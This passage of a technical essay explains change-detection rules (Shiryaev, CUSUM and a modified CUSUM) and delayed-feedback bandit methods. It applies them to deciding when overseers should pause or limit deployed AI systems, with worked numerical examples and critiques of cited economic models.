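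In the standard set-up, readings follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. A reading's likelihood ratio Λ is its probability under the second distribution divided by its probability under the first. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the change has happened.

Albert Shiryaev solved a Bayesian version of this problem in the 1960s. In his version, the change has a constant probability ρ of occurring at each reading, and the goal is to find the rule with the shortest average delay among those whose probability of a false alarm is at most α. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that the best rule is to update the probability that the change has already happened after each reading, and to raise the alarm when that probability crosses a threshold. A threshold of 1 − α is always high enough to keep the probability of a false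 alarm within α.

Each update has two steps. Suppose the probability of a problem is 10 percent and ρ is 1 percent. Before the next reading arrives, the probability rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, since a problem may have just begun. If the reading is three times as likely with a problem as without one, Bayes' rule gives

(0.109 × 3) / (0.109 × 3 + 0.891) = 0.268.

If the reading were instead three times as likely without a problem, the probability would fall to 0.039.

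Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this rule, again with ρ at 1 percent, for readings whose mean rises from 0 to 1 and whose standard deviation is 1.

| Probability of a false alarm | Average delay, in readings |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.9 |
| 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.056% | 18.6 |
| 0.00056% | 27.6 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds between four and five readings to the delay, however rare they already are. Weaker signals take much longer to detect. In another example, the mean rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in a plot of the readings, and the rule takes about 500 readings to detect it.

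### The CUSUM statistic

Shiryaev's rule requires an estimate of how often problems begin. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in the 1950s, does not. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. At each reading, the analyst adds the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and resets the score to zero if it has become negative:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln Λₙ).

The logarithm is negative on average before a problem begins, so the score stays near zero. Once the problem begins, the logarithm is positive on average and the score climbs. Without the reset, the score would fall far below zero during a long healthy period, and a later problem would take longer to detect.

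If readings have a standard deviation of 1 and a problem raises their mean from 0 to 1, ln Λ is the reading minus 0.5. The next table shows the score after each of eight made-up readings, with an alarm threshold of 4.5.

| Reading number | Reading | Evidence (ln Λ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
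| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.9 (alarm) |

A threshold of b guarantees that a healthy system runs for an average of at least e^b readings (90 here) before a false alarm. An older method, the Shewhart chart, tests each reading separately. For the same rate of false alarms, it would need a limit of about 2.3, which none of these readings reaches.

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes CUSUM as optimal in the sense that it has the shortest worst-case average delay among all rules with at least a given average time to a false alarm. The worst case is taken over every possible moment of change and every possible history before it. In the paper's simulations, Shiryaev's rule detected many of the later changes faster than CUSUM but was slower for changes at the very start. *Change-Point Detection for Lévy Processes* (Figueroa-López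 and Ólafsson, 2016) proves that CUSUM is also optimal in continuous time for a family of processes that can jump, including counts of events that arrive at a steady average rate.

### The price of fewer false alarms

When false alarms are rare, the average delay of the best rules is roughly

ln γ / I,

where γ is the average number of readings before a false alarm and I is the average of ln Λ after the change. Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much evidence each reading provides. For normally distributed readings whose mean shifts by θ standard deviations, I is θ²/2, so a signal half as strong takes four times as long to detect.

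Suppose the purchasing company takes a reading every hour and a fault shifts the mean by half a standard deviation, so I is 0.125. If it accepts two false alarms a year, γ is 4,380 and the delay is about 67 hours. If it accepts only one every ten years, γ is 87,600 and the delay is about 91 hours. Making false alarms 20 times rarer adds about one day of delay.

Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on N. If N averages 30 days and the delay is constant, W falls only from 0.91 to 0.88. This adds about $3,000 a year to the expected loss but cuts the cost of mistaken shutdowns from $20,000 a year to $1,000. If N averages 30 hours, W falls from 0.11 to 0.05, so the company loses more than half of the few races it would have won with the looser threshold.

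The stricter threshold also makes each alarm more likely to be real. The company expects one real problem a decade, so cutting false alarms from two a year to one a decade raises the share of alarms that are real from one in 21 to one in two. At one in 21, staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

A rule could have a long average time to a false alarm even if it sounded one on the first reading in half of all deployments, as long as it almost never did so afterwards. For short deployments, overseers should therefore limit the probability of a false alarm during the deployment.

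### From a random deadline to a delay penalty

These rules minimise the average delay, but overseers want to raise the alarm before the problem becomes irreversible. If the hazard of irreversibility is constant, a small change to CUSUM achieves this.

Suppose the problem has a probability h of becoming irreversible after each reading, so that N has a geometric distribution, the step-by-step counterpart of the exponential. If the alarm comes on the D-th reading after onset, the problem must have stayed reversible through D − 1 steps, so

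W = E[(1 − h)^(D − 1)],

where E denotes the average over possible delays.

Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, had studied a rule for minimising the average of the penalty

(β^D − 1)/(β − 1).

Setting β to 1 − h turns the penalty into (1 − (1 − h)^D)/h, and then

W = (1 − h × average penalty)/(1 − h).

The rule with the lowest average penalty is therefore the one with the highest W. With h at 5 percent, the penalty is 1 for an alarm on the first reading, 12.8 on the 20th and 19.9 on the 100th, and it never exceeds 20. After 100 readings the problem is almost certainly irreversible, so more delay makes little difference.

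Poor's formula also covers β above 1, where each further step of delay adds a larger penalty than the last. Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, suggests that such a penalty might suit losses that grow exponentially over time. A fault that copied itself from system to system would be one source of such losses. Poor warns that ordinary CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule under this kind of penalty.

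### The modified CUSUM

For the race against a geometric deadline, Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, use Poor's result to derive the best rule. It updates a score V, which starts at 1, by

Vₙ = max(1, Vₙ₋₁) × Λₙ × (1 − h),

and raises the alarm when V reaches a threshold. In logarithms, this is the ordinary CUSUM with ln(1 − h) added at every reading. Since ln(1 − h) is negative, evidence loses value as it ages. With h at 5 percent the deduction is 0.05 per reading, and the eight readings in the table above would give a final score of 4.59 instead of 4.9.

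If readings are independent and the analyst knows both distributions, the rule has the highest worst-case W of any rule with the same average time to a false alarm. The theorem as printed requires that Λ always exceed 1/(1 − h) when there is no problem. This is impossible because Λ then averages exactly 1, so it cannot always be above 1. The condition probably should require only that Λ sometimes exceeds that value, since otherwise no reading could raise the score above its starting level. Tartakovsky and colleagues also state the result for a limit on the probability of a false alarm within any window of a given length. Their proof of that version relies on the reverse of the relation between the two limits that their lemma establishes.

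The simulations compare this rule with ordinary CUSUM and limit the chance of a false alarm in any 20 readings to 0.1 percent, or about one false alarm per 20,000 readings.

| Mean time to the deadline, in readings | Shift in mean, in standard deviations | W, modified CUSUM | W, ordinary CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.375 | 0.370 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.618 | 0.612 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.786 | 0.785 |
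| 5 | 1.2 | 0.129 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.589 | 0.579 |

The modification gains at most one percentage point, so overseers who already use CUSUM would lose almost nothing by keeping it for signals this strong. They would gain far more from a better signal or a longer deadline.

Knowing how visible a fault will be matters more. With a mean deadline of 10 readings, a rule tuned for a shift of 2.0 standard deviations gave a W of 0.165 when the true shift was only 1.0. Tuning the rule for a shift of 1.2 raised W to 0.222, and lowered it only from 0.609 to 0.581 when the true shift was 2.0. Overseers who are unsure how visible a fault will be should therefore tune their alarm for a weak one.

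A simpler alternative is to add up the latest readings and raise the alarm when the total is high. This moving sum does not assume a particular shift, and its W was 0.245 when the true shift was 1.0. It did worse than the modified CUSUM when the CUSUM's assumptions were correct. For example, with a shift of 2.0 and a mean deadline of 20 readings, W was 0.639 for the moving sum and 0.784 for the modified CUSUM.

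### Fixed deadlines

Backup expiry dates and delayed deletions set a fixed, known deadline instead of a random one. In simulations by Tartakovsky and colleagues, the modified CUSUM detected a shift of 2.0 in time with probability 0.979 when the deadline was exactly 10 readings, compared with about 0.61 when the deadline was random with the same mean. The moving sum did better, at 0.996.

A fixed deadline helps only if it is long enough. With a shift of 1.2, W was 0.089 for a deadline of exactly 5 readings and 0.151 for a random deadline averaging 5. By the formula ln γ / I, detection at this false-alarm rate takes about 5 readings for a shift of 2.0 and about 14 for a shift of 1.2. A deadline of exactly 5 readings is therefore nearly always too short to detect the smaller shift, while a random deadline is occasionally much longer.

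Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, study rules that maximise the probability of an alarm within a fixed number of readings after onset. If the alarm must come on the first reading after onset, the Shewhart chart is optimal, because earlier readings contain no information about the problem. For longer windows, the rule that performs best on average adds up the evidence for every possible onset time still within the window and compares the total with a threshold that depends on the latest readings. They prove that once the window is long compared with ln γ / I, a constant threshold has nearly the best possible worst-case performance.

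That comparison gives a quick test for a proposed safeguard. Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions allows time for 48 hourly readings. If the alarm threshold is set to give two false alarms a year, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 17 readings to detect, so most alarms should come in time. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 67 readings, so most alarms would come too late. To detect the smaller shift in time, the provider would have to lengthen the hold, improve the monitor or accept more false alarms.

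### When evidence accumulates too slowly

Sometimes a problem becomes irreversible faster than the readings can reveal it. After onset, each reading raises the modified CUSUM's logarithmic score by an average of

I + ln(1 − h).

Once the problem has begun, the score tends to rise only if the information per reading, I, exceeds −ln(1 − h), which is close to h when h is small. If I is below that level, the score tends to fall.

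For example, suppose a fault shifts the mean by 0.3 standard deviations and has a 5 percent chance of becoming irreversible at each step. Then I = 0.3²/2 = 0.045, which is less than −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.051. The score therefore falls by about 0.006 per reading on average, and only an unusual run of readings will raise the alarm in time. The shift would have to exceed 0.32 standard deviations for the score to rise on average.

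No sudden collapse occurs at this boundary. If we approximate the score by Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, W is roughly proportional to

γ^(−μ/(I + μ)), where μ = −ln(1 − h).

When I is much larger than μ, the exponent is near zero, and overseers can make false alarms very rare while reducing W only slightly. When I equals μ, W falls with the square root of γ, and when I is smaller than μ, W falls faster. The table gives approximate values of W for the modified CUSUM with h at 5 percent.

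| Shift in mean | Information per reading | One false alarm per 100 readings | Per 1,000 | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The choice of rule matters a little more when the signal is this weak. At one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the same approximation gives about 0.10 for the weakest signal with ordinary CUSUM, instead of 0.13.

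A second monitor with the same sensitivity and independent errors would double the information per reading and raise that 0.13 to about 0.23. Taking readings twice as often has a similar effect only if each reading still adds as much new information as before. If the extra readings mostly repeat the same information, I falls along with h and the overseers gain nothing.

Lowering the threshold also works if false alarms cause little trouble. At one false alarm per 100 readings, W is 0.39, which may be acceptable if an alarm triggers only a closer look. Closer looks can also be scheduled. With the same 5 percent hazard, a thorough check every ten readings that always found the problem would give a W of 0.80 without an alarm. For faults that barely disturb the readings, spending money on such checks will usually help more than spending it on a better alarm rule.

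## Deciding whether to continue when no alarm has come

An alarm rule specifies when overseers should stop a system. On most days no alarm comes, and they still have to decide whether to keep the system running. A long period without an alarm is reassuring only if they would probably have detected a problem by now.

### Inference from silence

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a newly deployed system has had a serious problem from the start. If detection has a constant hazard λ, a problem stays hidden for t days with probability e^(−λt). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a problem is present after t quiet days is

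p × e^(−λt) / (p × e^(−λt) + 1 − p),

where p is the initial chance. If detection takes 10 days on average, 20 quiet days lower the chance from 20 percent to 3.3 percent. If detection takes 100 days on average, they lower it only to 17 percent.

In both cases, about half of the remaining probability of a hidden problem is the probability of one that is already irreversible. With a mean time to the point of no return of 30 days, 49 percent of problems pass it by day 20, whether detection is fast or slow. After 20 quiet days with the slower detection, there is an 8.3 percent chance that a hidden problem exists and is already irreversible, and an 8.7 percent chance that one exists and overseers could still correct it.

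These figures assume that the two times are independent and that detection continues at the same rate after the point of no return. The table shows how much the second assumption matters.

| Detection after the point of no return | Chance of a hidden problem, mean detection 10 days | Share already irreversible | Chance of a hidden problem, mean detection 100 days | Share already irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
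| Continues as before | 3.3% | 49% | 17.0% | 49% |
| Stops, for example because the fault destroys the logs | 7.0% | 77% | 17.8% | 51% |
| Is immediate, because the damage is obvious | 1.7% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |

If detection stops once a problem becomes irreversible, the absence of an alarm cannot rule a problem out, however long it lasts. In the base case, a quarter of problems become irreversible before anyone detects them, so the chance of a hidden problem never falls below 5.9 percent.

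Problems can also begin later. The purchasing company expects about one serious problem a decade, so after a long time without an alarm, the chance that it has a hidden problem settles at about 0.3 percent if detection takes 10 days on average, and about 2.7 percent if it takes 100.

### Another day or a pause

Each further day of operation brings some benefit but also adds to the chance that a hidden problem becomes irreversible. Suppose the purchasing agent earns $1,000 a day and an irreversible problem costs $1 million. Assume again that timely corrections always work and that problems do no harm before the point of no return. The expected daily loss from continuing is the chance that a hidden, reversible problem is present, times 1/30, times $1 million.

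The table also gives the value of an audit that finds every problem. An audit helps only if it finds a reversible problem that would otherwise become irreversible before detection. Without the audit, this would happen to 25 percent of reversible problems with the faster detection and 77 percent with the slower.

| Mean detection time | Quiet days so far | Chance of a hidden problem | Chance of one that is still reversible | Expected loss per day of continuing | Value of a perfect audit |
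|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0 | 20% | 20% | $6,700 | $50,000 |
| 10 days | 20 | 3.3% | 1.7% | $560 | $4,200 |
| 10 days | 60 | 0.06% | 0.01% | $3 | $20 |
| 100 days | 0 | 20% | 20% | $6,700 | $153,800 |
| 100 days | 20 | 17.0% | 8.7% | $2,900 | $67,100 |
| 100 days | 60 | 12.1% | 1.6% | $540 | $12,600 |

Most of the risk comes early, so the company should consider the whole run. If it looked only one day ahead, it would never start, because the first day earns $1,000 and adds about $6,700 of expected loss. Without an audit, the expected loss over a long deployment is $50,000 with the faster detection and about $154,000 with the slower. If the agent keeps earning $1,000 a day throughout, the deployment pays for itself after about 50 days with the faster detection and 154 with the slower.

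Once the agent is running, continuing becomes less risky every day at both detection speeds, but for different reasons. After 60 days without an alarm, faster detection has nearly ruled out a problem. With slower detection, there is still a 12 percent chance of a problem, and continuing adds little risk mainly because any problem has probably already become irreversible.

Instead of waiting for an alarm, the company could pause the agent as a precaution. Assume that a pause lasts five days, costs $5,000 in lost earnings, and lets the company audit the agent's work while any problem gets no worse. With the faster detection, a pause before launch is worthwhile if the audit would find at least 10 percent of problems. After 20 quiet days, even a perfect audit would not justify the lost earnings. With the slower detection, the audit needs to find only 3 percent of problems for a pause before launch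 to be worthwhile, 7 percent after 20 quiet days, and 40 percent after 60. Pausing is therefore better than waiting when ordinary detection is slow and any problem is probably still reversible.

The pause has to include an investigation. An idle agent sets off few alarms, so five days without an alarm while the agent is switched off are hardly evidence that it is safe. A pause can also add risk if the deadline keeps approaching, as when a backup is about to expire.

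A fixed deadline changes the best time to pause. If every problem became irreversible after exactly 30 days, the company could wait until just before day 30 and audit only if no alarm had come. With the faster detection, this would prevent the same losses as an audit before launch but avoid the cost of the audit in the 19 percent of cases where the company had already found a problem.

### Pausing AI development

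Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes a similar comparison for a whole AI developer. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A pause in developing stronger models gives safety researchers time to learn, but the developer's current models stay in use and remain dangerous. A short pause lowers the total risk if

m × A > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives, so a gain of 0.086 cuts all later hazard by about 8 percent.

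In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe with probability 75 percent. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 50 times as much risk as it adds. As development proceeds, the current models become more dangerous and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9, a pause adds more risk than it removes. A pause reduces risk only if the developer learns during it. If the developer used the pause only to serve customers, it would learn half as fast, and pauses would start adding more risk than they remove at month 14.8.

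A pause sometimes works better if it starts later. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models, a 12-month pause works best when it begins in month 9.2. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if the pause begins at once. All these figures depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan fitted it to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

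Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a less cautious conclusion by counting the deaths from disease and ageing that would continue during a delay and that advanced AI might prevent. In this model, the best delay is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate. It is short when safety improves very fast, because little waiting is needed, and usually also when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and also counting future generations could justify much longer delays.

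In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject this kind of weighing for actions suspected of causing severe harm to the public at large. They argue that nobody should take such an action without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and that its proponents must supply the proof. Waiting without an alarm is a slow way to meet that standard. Lowering a 20 percent chance of a problem to 0.1 percent would take 55 days without an alarm if detection takes 10 days on average, and about a year and a half if it takes 100. The system would also have to be running during that time, which the principle forbids, so the proof would have to come from tests that cannot cause the harm.

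### Catastrophes already under way

In the base case, overseers usually detect a problem while they can still prevent the loss. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies a harder situation, in which the first visible sign is the catastrophe itself. A planner controls a stock, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide or the number of people infected in a pandemic. If the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, which occurs after a random, exponentially distributed delay, and the planner never observes the trigger.

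Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater on thin ice. The first crack makes the break inevitable, but the skater can still reduce the harm by heading for the shore before the ice gives way. The crack corresponds to the point of no return and the break to the moment of detection. Detection always comes too late to prevent the catastrophe, so W is 0. The earlier formula for the value of a correction right left out any benefit from acting after the point of no return, which is the only benefit left in this model once the catastrophe has been triggered.

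The planner therefore has to judge the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way. Liski and Salanié call this probability the legacy of past experiments, where an experiment means raising the stock to a level nobody has tried before. Suppose a single step had a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold and the mean delay is 10 days. By the same formula as for a hidden problem, the legacy is 13 percent after 5 quiet days and 3.3 percent after 20. A recent, rapid rise therefore leaves a larger legacy than an equal rise long ago.

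The legacy determines which of two dangers matters more. At the level where the planner stops raising the stock for good,

marginal gain = k × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′].

Here π is the legacy, h is the chance that one more unit of stock crosses the threshold if earlier units have not, and D is the damage from a catastrophe. D′ is the extra damage from one more unit of stock when the catastrophe occurs, and k discounts for the delay. The planner worries only about triggering a catastrophe if there is no legacy, and only about making it worse if one is certain to come.

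Which of the two theorems applies depends on which of these concerns calls for a lower stock. The first covers cases in which avoiding triggering a catastrophe calls for a lower stock than limiting the damage from one already on its way. Lowering the stock then does little to reduce the damage, and a planner with a larger legacy lets the stock rise further to collect the gains while they last. In a pandemic example, the planner lets infections rise from 32 to between 50 and 110 (in the model's units), with higher totals for larger legacies. The theorem links the final level to the legacy at the moment of stopping, but Liski and Salanié confirm the effect of the *initial* legacy with simulations for the pandemic and a proof for a simple model of carbon emissions.

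The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the damage depends strongly on the size of the stock at the time of the catastrophe. Here, a larger legacy makes the planner more cautious at first. If it is large enough, the planner cuts the stock, waits while the legacy shrinks, and then raises the stock again. The stock's long-run level does not depend on the initial legacy. In a second pandemic example, the planner imposes a complete lockdown but eventually lets infections return to their original level.

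The same reasoning can apply to an AI agent's access to a company's systems. Suppose each additional system brings a one-off gain of $15,000 and has a 2 percent chance of letting in an unseen attacker who later causes $1 million of damage. Ignoring discounting, if the company were sure that no attack was under way, it would not expand access, because the expected damage from another system is $20,000. Suppose instead there is a 40 percent chance that an attack is already under way. If each additional system adds only $5,000 to the damage from that attack, the expected cost of expanding falls to 0.6 × $20,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $14,000, so the company should expand. If each system adds $60,000 to the damage, removing one saves an expected 0.4 × $60,000 = $24,000 and costs $15,000, so the company should cut access.

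The bolder policy is risky if the company has overestimated the legacy. In Liski and Salanié's carbon example, a planner whose initial legacy is above a critical level keeps emitting until a catastrophe is certain, even if none had been triggered at the start. Before relying on the argument for the bolder policy, a company should look for direct evidence of an attack, which the planner in the model cannot do.

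Liski and Salanié also suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had looser Covid-19 policies than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist considered the virus uncontainable, which they interpret as belief in a large legacy. This explanation doesn't fit their model well, because in the model a large legacy leads to a strict early lockdown, while they attribute the Finnish and Norwegian restrictions to belief in a small one.

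### The dispute over AI adoption

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty over AI's harms is a reason to adopt it slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a more productive technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, each sector using the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. Until then, every quiet year makes a disaster seem less likely. A sector should adopt the technology when

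extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being locked in,

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly hazard of the disaster if it is, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back.

In their example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and η is one half. The extra output in the first year must then exceed 0.5 percent of the loss from being locked in. After 40 quiet years, μ is 3.3 percent and the required share is 0.08 percent. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others gradually. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.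 If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and there would be no reason to delay.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024; Gans and Gan are different economists) challenges the assumption that years without an alarm are informative regardless of how much people use the technology. In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing if no one adopts it.

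The next table applies the model to a technology that has a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, causes damage of 4. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Gans calls evidence that does not depend on adoption "lab learning", and the table assumes that lab tests discover half of harmful technologies.

| How the planner learns | Can adoption be undone? | Best first-period adoption, 20% chance of harm | Best first-period adoption, 27% chance of harm |
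|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 45% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

At a 27 percent chance of harm, the technology's expected payoff is 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.08 per period, before counting the value of learning. If adoption is reversible, the technology is still worth adopting everywhere for one period to find out whether it is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, learning through use moves both planners towards partial adoption. The optimist holds back to limit irreversible harm, while the pessimist adopts some of the technology to learn about it.

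The table's figures come from solving the model directly, because two of the cut-offs in the 2024 draft are too high. For reversible adoption, the draft has a minus sign where its derivation gives a plus. In this example, that error raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 39 to 61 percent. For irreversible adoption, the draft omits the check that partial adoption beats no adoption, so it puts the maximum at 33 percent instead of about 28.5. Correcting both errors does not change the direction of Gans's results.

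The two sides differ on whether evidence of harm comes with time or with use. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed it comes with time mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. The strength of each argument also depends on whether adoption can be reversed. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, concludes that there is "no reason to delay" when only real use reveals harms. That is true in the model if adoption is reversible, but the optimist in the third row does delay. In his column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) takes a position closer to that row, accepting that AI's effects may be hard to reverse and recommending small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

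### Slowing down in the base case

Overseers of a single system face the same question when they consider limiting its use. If they cut use to a tenth of its normal level, the effect on W depends on whether the cut slows detection, damage or both.

| What slows down with use | W at normal use | W at a tenth of normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Only the damage | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Both damage and detection | 0.75 | 0.75 |
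| Only detection | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The first row fits a company that audits an agent's work on a fixed schedule while the harm depends on how much the agent does. This case is closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. In the second row, users find faults by running into them, so a slower rollout delays both detection and irreversibility without changing which comes first. The third row covers faults that are found only through use but become irreversible on a fixed date, such as when a backup expires. Before slowing a system down, overseers should therefore check how they detected its past problems.

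If detection depends on use, limiting use also makes the absence of an alarm less informative. At a tenth of normal use, 20 days without an alarm are only as informative as two days at normal use. They lower a 20 percent chance of a problem to 17 percent, whereas 20 days at normal use would lower it to 3.3 percent.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, in which a regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm at once or test it in a restricted trial, or sandbox. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. This works best for harms that appear in a small trial, but as Gans points out, some effects of AI emerge only when many people change their behaviour in response to it.

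In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow evidence about a technology to come both from the passage of time and from its use. They study a firm that may know more than its regulator and that gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. They prove that the regulator can secure the best worst-case outcome with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Going slowly has value because the firm can stop expanding if bad news comes but cannot reverse the expansion it has already made.

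Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm since. The strength of this evidence depends on how quickly the harm would have appeared. If a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without one would reduce the probability that it is coming from 20 percent to only about 18 percent.

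## Learning from repeated deployments when feedback is late

Most organisations deploy AI systems repeatedly and adjust each deployment based on earlier ones. If harm takes months to surface, they make many deployments before they learn how the first one turned out. Bandit theory can quantify the loss caused by such delays, but most of its guarantees assume that no mistake is permanent.

### Bandits and regret

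In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms, and sees only the reward from the chosen one. The player has to try each arm often enough to find the best, but also wants to use the best one as much as possible. In AI oversight, the arms could be different models, or one model with different permissions, and feedback is delayed when harm is discovered late.

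Regret measures the reward a player loses while learning which arm is best. It is the total reward from always choosing the best arm, minus the reward the player gets. Suppose the purchasing company can send each order to one of two agents, which handle 95 and 90 percent of orders correctly. If it sends 1,000 orders to the worse agent before settling on the better one, its regret is 50 correctly handled orders. With a good method, regret grows much more slowly than the number of orders, so the average regret per order falls towards zero.

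### What a delay costs

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems but multiplies it in adversarial ones. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution in a stochastic problem, while in an adversarial problem they can follow any sequence, including one an opponent chose to mislead the player.

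Suppose the company alternates between its two agents until it is confident which is better, and each result arrives 100 orders late. The delay makes it alternate for 100 more orders. Half of these go to the worse agent, which on average gets 2.5 fewer of them right than the better agent would. This loss occurs only once, whether the company goes on to handle ten thousand orders or a million.

Suppose a fraudster changes tactics every 101 orders. The company learns which agent copes better with the current tactic only when that tactic is about to change, so it learns about as much from each block of 101 orders as it would from a single order without the delay. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running several copies of a learning method in rotation, each of which waits for its own result before choosing again. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds,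 a delay of 99 rounds makes their bound on regret ten times larger.

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best possible order of growth in the adversarial case as

√(TK) + √D,

where T is the number of rounds, K the number of arms and D the sum of all the delays. With two agents and a delay of 100, the two terms are about 141 and 1,000 after 10,000 orders, and about 1,414 and 10,000 after a million. The delay now appears as an added term, but it stays about seven times as large as the other term however long the company continues.

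Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, compared a popular method that always picks the most promising arm with one that rotates through the arms and eliminates the bad ones. When results are late, the first method can keep choosing a bad arm for the whole delay, and can repeat the mistake with each arm in turn. In simulations with 20 arms, the rotating method did better once the delay reached about 200 rounds.

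### Harm that has not surfaced yet

When overseers have heard of no harm from a deployment, either it caused none or the harm has not been discovered yet. Advertisers have the same problem with sales, since an advertisement that has not led to a sale may still do so. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, cite data from the advertising company Criteo in which only 35 percent of sales came within an hour of the advertisement and about 13 percent came more than two weeks later.

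Their solution is to count each past use only in proportion to the chance that its result would be visible by now:

estimated rate = events seen so far / Σ F(age of each use),

where F(a) is the probability that an event surfaces within a days. Suppose the purchasing company has used a new agent 100 times a day for ten days, and harm takes 10 days on average to surface, with an exponential distribution. The 1,000 uses then count as only about 399. If four harmful uses have come to light, the estimated rate is 1 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

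This correction requires the company to know the distribution of delays. If harm actually took 100 days on average to surface, the 1,000 uses would count as only 53 and the estimated rate would be 7.5 percent. Vernade and colleagues suggest learning the distribution from historical data, but incident records often understate detection delays, which would make the agent look safer than it is.

They also study censored feedback, where the player stops receiving results after a fixed time. If the company deletes its logs after 14 days, it will only ever see 75 percent of harms. For rare harms, it needs about a third more uses to tell two agents apart.

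*Variance-Adaptive Upper Confidence Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Kaplan–Meier Survival Estimation* (2026) builds a bandit method on the standard estimate of a survival curve from censored times. The method assumes that a minimum share of cases remains under observation up to the time of interest. Successful correction makes this assumption hard to satisfy, since only 1.8 percent of races in the base case are still in progress after 30 days.

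### Quantiles and biased results

Average delays can be misleading here too. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that in stochastic problems where delays are unrelated to rewards, regret is at most about

R/q + d(q),

where R is the regret without delay and d(q) is the time by which a share q of results have arrived. The bound holds for every q, so the most favourable one applies. For the earlier detector that finds 90 percent of problems after a day and the rest after 91 days, choosing q = 0.9 makes the delay term one day, although the mean is 10. Even if a fifth of results never arrived, which would make the mean infinite, the player could still learn from the rest. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) extends the quantile result to arms with shared features, where trying one arm also provides information about others.

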